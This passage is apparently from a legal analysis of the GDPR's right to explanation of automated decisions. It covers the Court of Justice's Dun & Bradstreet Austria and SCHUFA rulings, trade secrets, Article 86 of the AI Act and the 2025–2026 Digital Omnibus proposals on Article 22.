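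Counterfactuals do not entirely avoid the problem of trade secrets either. If the lender adds that eight years at the same address would also have been enough, the applicant learns that five more years there would have helped her as much as another €1,250 a month, so each year counts as much as about €250 of monthly income. A few counterfactuals can reveal the relative weights in a formula this simple, though they would reveal much less about a complicated model.

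### Trade secrets after the ruling

A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice took this procedure from its case law on litigation, under which a national judge may inspect personal data before deciding whether to disclose all or part of them to the other party.

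Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance how access and trade secrets will be balanced. Courts will now find it harder to protect a score formula simply because their legislature wanted it protected, as Germany's Federal Court of Justice did in 2014. Wachter and colleagues had expected the balance usually to favour a general account that left out the weights. That may still happen in individual cases, but a controller can no longer decide it alone.

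Several commentators think the procedure is too burdensome for the people it is meant to help. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions, because it excludes detailed technical information and makes the balancing burdensome. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, also fears that the balancing could hinder accountability, and argues that trade secrets should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases. CK's own case supports their concern, because more than five years after she won a final judgment in 2019, the courts were still working out what D&B had to tell her.

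### Whether the ruling refutes the paper

Most later writers treat the existence of the right as settled. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, concludes that the Court has ended the discussion for the time being, and that people have a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions. The survey *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise reports that the Court "settled it". Loredan's student essay, *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* (2026), is slightly more cautious, saying that the judgment "arguably confirmed" the right. But *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) still describes scholars as divided between a right to be informed and a right to explanation. A nearby footnote cites a web page last consulted in December 2024, so the passage may be older than the ruling.

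The judgment is very difficult to reconcile with the view that Article 15 covers only system functionality. Its formal answer requires the controller to explain what it "actually applied" to the person's data, and its reasoning expressly extends the right to the result. Loredan's caution still has some basis, because the formal answer also refers to "procedure and principles", which a defender of the paper could read as a description of the system.

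The Court did not, however, add an explanation to the safeguards in Article 22(3) or make Recital 71 binding. It also did not say whether a notice under Article 13 or 14 must explain a specific decision. It repeated that these notices form a whole with the right of access, which could revive the argument that the same words must have the same content throughout. Radtke answers with an earlier ruling, *Österreichische Post*, in which the Court distinguished Article 15 from the notification duties because Article 15 gives the person a genuine right of access. On this view, the notice can describe the system in general, and the controller must explain the particular decision if the person later asks about it. Otherwise, a person who made an access request would learn nothing about the decision beyond what was already in the notice.

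## Which decisions are covered

Wachter and colleagues also argued that even if a court or legislature established a right to an explanation of a specific decision, it would apply only to "a very narrow range of cases". This argument does not depend on what "logic involved" means. It has mattered more since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, because people now have such a right and need to know when they can use it.

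Most of the limits come from Article 22(1), which covers a decision only if it is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the data subject. Wachter and colleagues apply both conditions to the right of access because Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22. The words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h) could allow a court to apply the right more broadly, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice dealt only with decisions that meet both conditions.

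### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Suppose the lender's computer produces the score of 495, and an employee clicks "refuse" without opening the file. In 2017 it was unclear whether Article 22 covered this refusal. The German commentator Mario Martini thought the article did not apply to processing that only assists or prepares a human decision. If he was right, even a nominal human role could deprive the applicant of the safeguards and any information about the logic. Lee Bygrave, a legal scholar who had studied the similar wording of the 1995 Directive, disagreed. He thought a decision formally made by a person still counted as automated if nobody actively assessed the computer's result before adopting it.

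Wachter and colleagues considered the strict reading a loophole but thought the drafting history supported it. Parliament wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and the final text kept only "solely". This is good evidence that Article 22 excludes decisions to which a human gives some real thought. It is weaker evidence against Bygrave, because a decision that nobody has examined is automated in practice. Wachter and colleagues recommended returning to Parliament's phrase or adding examples to the law.

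The legislators did neither, but the data protection authorities adopted a position close to Bygrave's. The Article 29 Working Party wrote in its guidelines of February 2018 that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Human review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The employee who clicks "refuse" would fail this test. The Working Party did not specify how often a reviewer must depart from the computer's result for the review to look genuine.

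Wachter and colleagues found another gap in Austrian practice under the Directive. The Austrian data protection authority ruled in one case that there was no automated decision about an individual, because the criteria described a "peer group" and not the person. Since profiling generally compares people with groups, this reasoning could have put much of it outside the law.

### Legal or similarly significant effects

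A decision has legal effects if it changes a person's legal status. In most cases nobody has a legal right to a loan or a job, so Wachter and colleagues conclude that an automatic refusal of either has no legal effect. The refusal may still have a "similarly significant" effect. Recital 71 gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. Martini suggested that being unable to choose a payment method such as PayPal could also qualify.

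The same refusal may barely affect a wealthy applicant but be a disaster for a poor one. The GDPR does not specify whether to judge significance from the person's own position or by an external standard, and in practice the person may have to prove the effect on them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi asked legislators to choose a standard. Legislators have not done so, but the Working Party's guidelines combine the two. Their criteria include whether a decision significantly affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. Vulnerability also counts, for instance where a company keeps showing advertisements for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty.

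The Court of Justice has not set a high threshold so far. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, CK could not get a contract that cost only €10 a month, and the Court still treated her case as one of automated decision-making.

### Contracts, consent and authorisation by law

A right to explanation based on Article 22(3) would be narrower still, because that paragraph covers only the contract and consent cases. Where EU or national law authorises the decision, the GDPR requires that law to set the "suitable measures". According to German commentary that Wachter and colleagues cite, these measures should reduce discrimination and bias but need not include disclosing the algorithm.

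The contract exception worried Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi for a different reason. The GDPR does not define when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, so controllers might decide this for themselves. Because consent is a separate exception, a controller can rely on the contract without asking the person first. The person could contest the result, but could not object to a computer making the decision.

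The Working Party interpreted necessity more strictly than Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had feared. Its guidelines require the controller to show that the automated decision is necessary, which it cannot do if an effective and less intrusive method exists. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has also made the limits of Article 22(3) less important, because the Court based the right to explanation on Article 15, which does not depend on which exception the controller uses.

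### A prohibition or a right to object

Wachter and colleagues point out that the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision could mean that such decisions are prohibited unless an exception applies, or that they are allowed until the person objects.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. An employer receives forty applications and lets a program reject most of them without anyone reading them. No law authorises this, and the applicants have not consented. We can assume that the program is not necessary for a contract either, since a manager could easily have read forty applications. One rejected applicant, who skipped the privacy notice, thinks a manager turned her down and never objects.

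If Article 22 is a prohibition, the employer broke the law when the program rejected her. A data protection authority can investigate and fine the employer even though she has taken no action. The employer must either let a person make the decisions or qualify for an exception, for example by obtaining explicit consent. If it relies on an exception, it must give applicants the safeguards.

If Article 22 is only a right to object, the employer has not breached it and needs no exception until someone objects. It also does not owe the applicant the Article 22(3) safeguards, which apply only to decisions made under the contract and consent exceptions, so adding a right to explanation there would not help her. This is perverse, because an employer that got consent would owe its applicants more than one that ignored the exceptions. She would keep any right to an explanation under Article 15, which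 applies to automated decisions on both readings of Article 22.

The 1995 Directive contained the same ambiguity, and member states resolved it differently. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden enacted a general prohibition with exceptions. In the United Kingdom, people could ask a controller not to make automated decisions about them, except where the law exempted the decision. If they had not asked, the controller had to tell them that it had made an automated decision and what the outcome was.

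Wachter and colleagues thought both readings of the GDPR were viable, but recommended that legislators rewrite Article 22 as a clear prohibition. A prohibition would protect people who do not know that decisions about them are automated, and would make the authorities responsible for enforcement. Most of the national laws they describe already worked this way. The Working Party interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in its guidelines, and the Court of Justice did the same five years later.

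### The Court's SCHUFA ruling

The Court gave its *SCHUFA* ruling, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. The case is separate from the German Federal Court of Justice's 2014 judgment, which concerned the same credit agency. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* (2024), a bank employee had made the final decision.

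If SCHUFA had been right, OQ could not have obtained an explanation of her score from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained it because banks generally do not know how an agency arrives at a score. To avoid this gap, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, continue or end a contract. The German court in OQ's case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low.

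Under the ruling, Article 22 can cover preparatory processing, at least where the preparation largely determines the result, contrary to Martini's view. The agency can no longer avoid the article just because a bank employee signs off on the decision. Noguera reports that companies had generally believed a final human step was enough to avoid the article, and expects the ruling to affect insurance, health, housing and employment as well. The ruling probably also defeats the Austrian argument about peer groups, because SCHUFA scores people by assigning them to groups with similar characteristics, and the Court still treated the score as a decision about OQ.

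But the Court did not say how carefully an employee must review a result from the company's own computer, because SCHUFA's score involved no human. In the invented case of the employee who clicks "refuse", a court would still have to choose between Martini's and Bygrave's views. It is also unclear what "strongly" means. If a lender seriously weighs a score against other evidence, neither the lender nor the agency that supplied the score may be making an automated decision.

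The Court held that Article 22 contains "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the person affected does not invoke it. The employer in the example therefore broke the law even though the rejected applicant never objected. SCHUFA needed an exception to the prohibition, and the Court left it to the German court to decide whether national law provided one.

The ruling also narrows the gap that Wachter and colleagues saw for decisions authorised by law. The Court held that a law authorising such decisions must include at least the three safeguards in Article 22(3), and must also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. The Court drew on Recital 71 for this list, but did not include the explanation mentioned there. As of 2023, then, the Court had not contradicted the paper's view of the safeguards.

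### Article 86 of the AI Act

A person whose lender seriously considers a computer's recommendation may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some people in this position a separate right to one. Article 86 applies to decisions an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, so it also covers decisions a human makes with a system's help.

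| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human role** | None, or too little to count | Any, if the decision is based on the system's output |
| **Systems** | Any automated processing of personal data | High-risk AI systems in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure |
| **Effects** | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider that they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
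| **Who must explain** | The controller | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system |
| **Content** | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |

Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help to decide on public benefits. Article 86 would therefore apply when a bank employee relies on such a system to refuse credit. It probably would not cover the invented lender's formula, because the Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Who must explain the decision is also less clear when a bank buys a score from an agency that runs the system itself. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", but Article 86 does not expressly require it to describe how the system handled the person's data.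 The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before, the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, reports that the provisions on Annex III systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the provisional agreement of May 2026 had already set fixed dates for a related right in Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are using a high-risk system on them.

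Article 86 of the AI Act is in a different chapter from the main rules on high-risk systems, so a claimant could argue that it has applied since August 2026. A deployer could answer that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules for those systems do not yet apply. The deployer's argument seems better, so a person who wants an explanation now would probably do better to rely on the GDPR where she can.

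### The proposal to amend Article 22

The Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus of November 2025. It would replace people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that controllers may make such decisions only under the existing exceptions. Under the new text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

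The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi, 2026) objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This is doubtful, because a rule that allows automated decisions "only where" certain conditions are met is still a prohibition, and the proposal removes the wording that allowed Article 22 to be read otherwise. The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Working Party's guidelines, a lender whose staff could decide just as effectively would struggle to show that automating the decision was necessary, but under the proposal it would not have to show this. Wachter and colleagues had asked legislators to clarify "necessary" because they feared that controllers would define it for themselves, and the Commission would clarify it largely in the controllers' favour.

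The member states have been more cautious about restructuring the article. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to drop the change. In a later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the recital on Article 22 again refers to a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but keeps the Commission's point about contracts. Under the recital, controllers should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods, but they still do not have to consider using a person.

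The governments' ambassadors were due to approve the June draft, but Il Sole 24 Ore's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the item came off their agenda. The governments agreed on a position in October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White's article on the agreement, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, concentrates on personal data, AI training and cookies, and does not mention Article 22.

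Parliament has not yet settled its own position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Its two lead committees published a joint draft in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says this draft largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties committee had proposed earlier that month.

### Binding explanations and outside audits

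Wachter and colleagues suggested that if legislators followed the recommendation to add an explanation to the safeguards in Article 22(3), controllers might only need to disclose the feature weights, the decision tree or classification structure, and the general logic. They also warned that requiring every system to be interpretable by humans could hold back innovation and useful applications. Legislators have not added the safeguard. Instead, they created an express right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act, which covers a different set of decisions. The right under the GDPR depends on the Court's interpretation of Article 15.

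The paper's proposal for outside audits has made less progress. Wachter and colleagues intended the audits for cases where a system is too complex to explain usefully to the person affected, or where trade secrets hinder an explanation. They proposed either giving the data protection authorities more powers or creating a European regulator for algorithms, which could certify systems before use and inspect them afterwards.

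The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly serves this purpose, since an authority or court can look at information that the controller wants to keep secret. But it starts only when someone asks for an explanation, and it covers only that person's case. Authorities can already carry out data protection audits under the GDPR, but a controller does not need to pass one before using a system. The AI Act will require checks before high-risk systems go on the market, but for most Annex III systems, including credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself.
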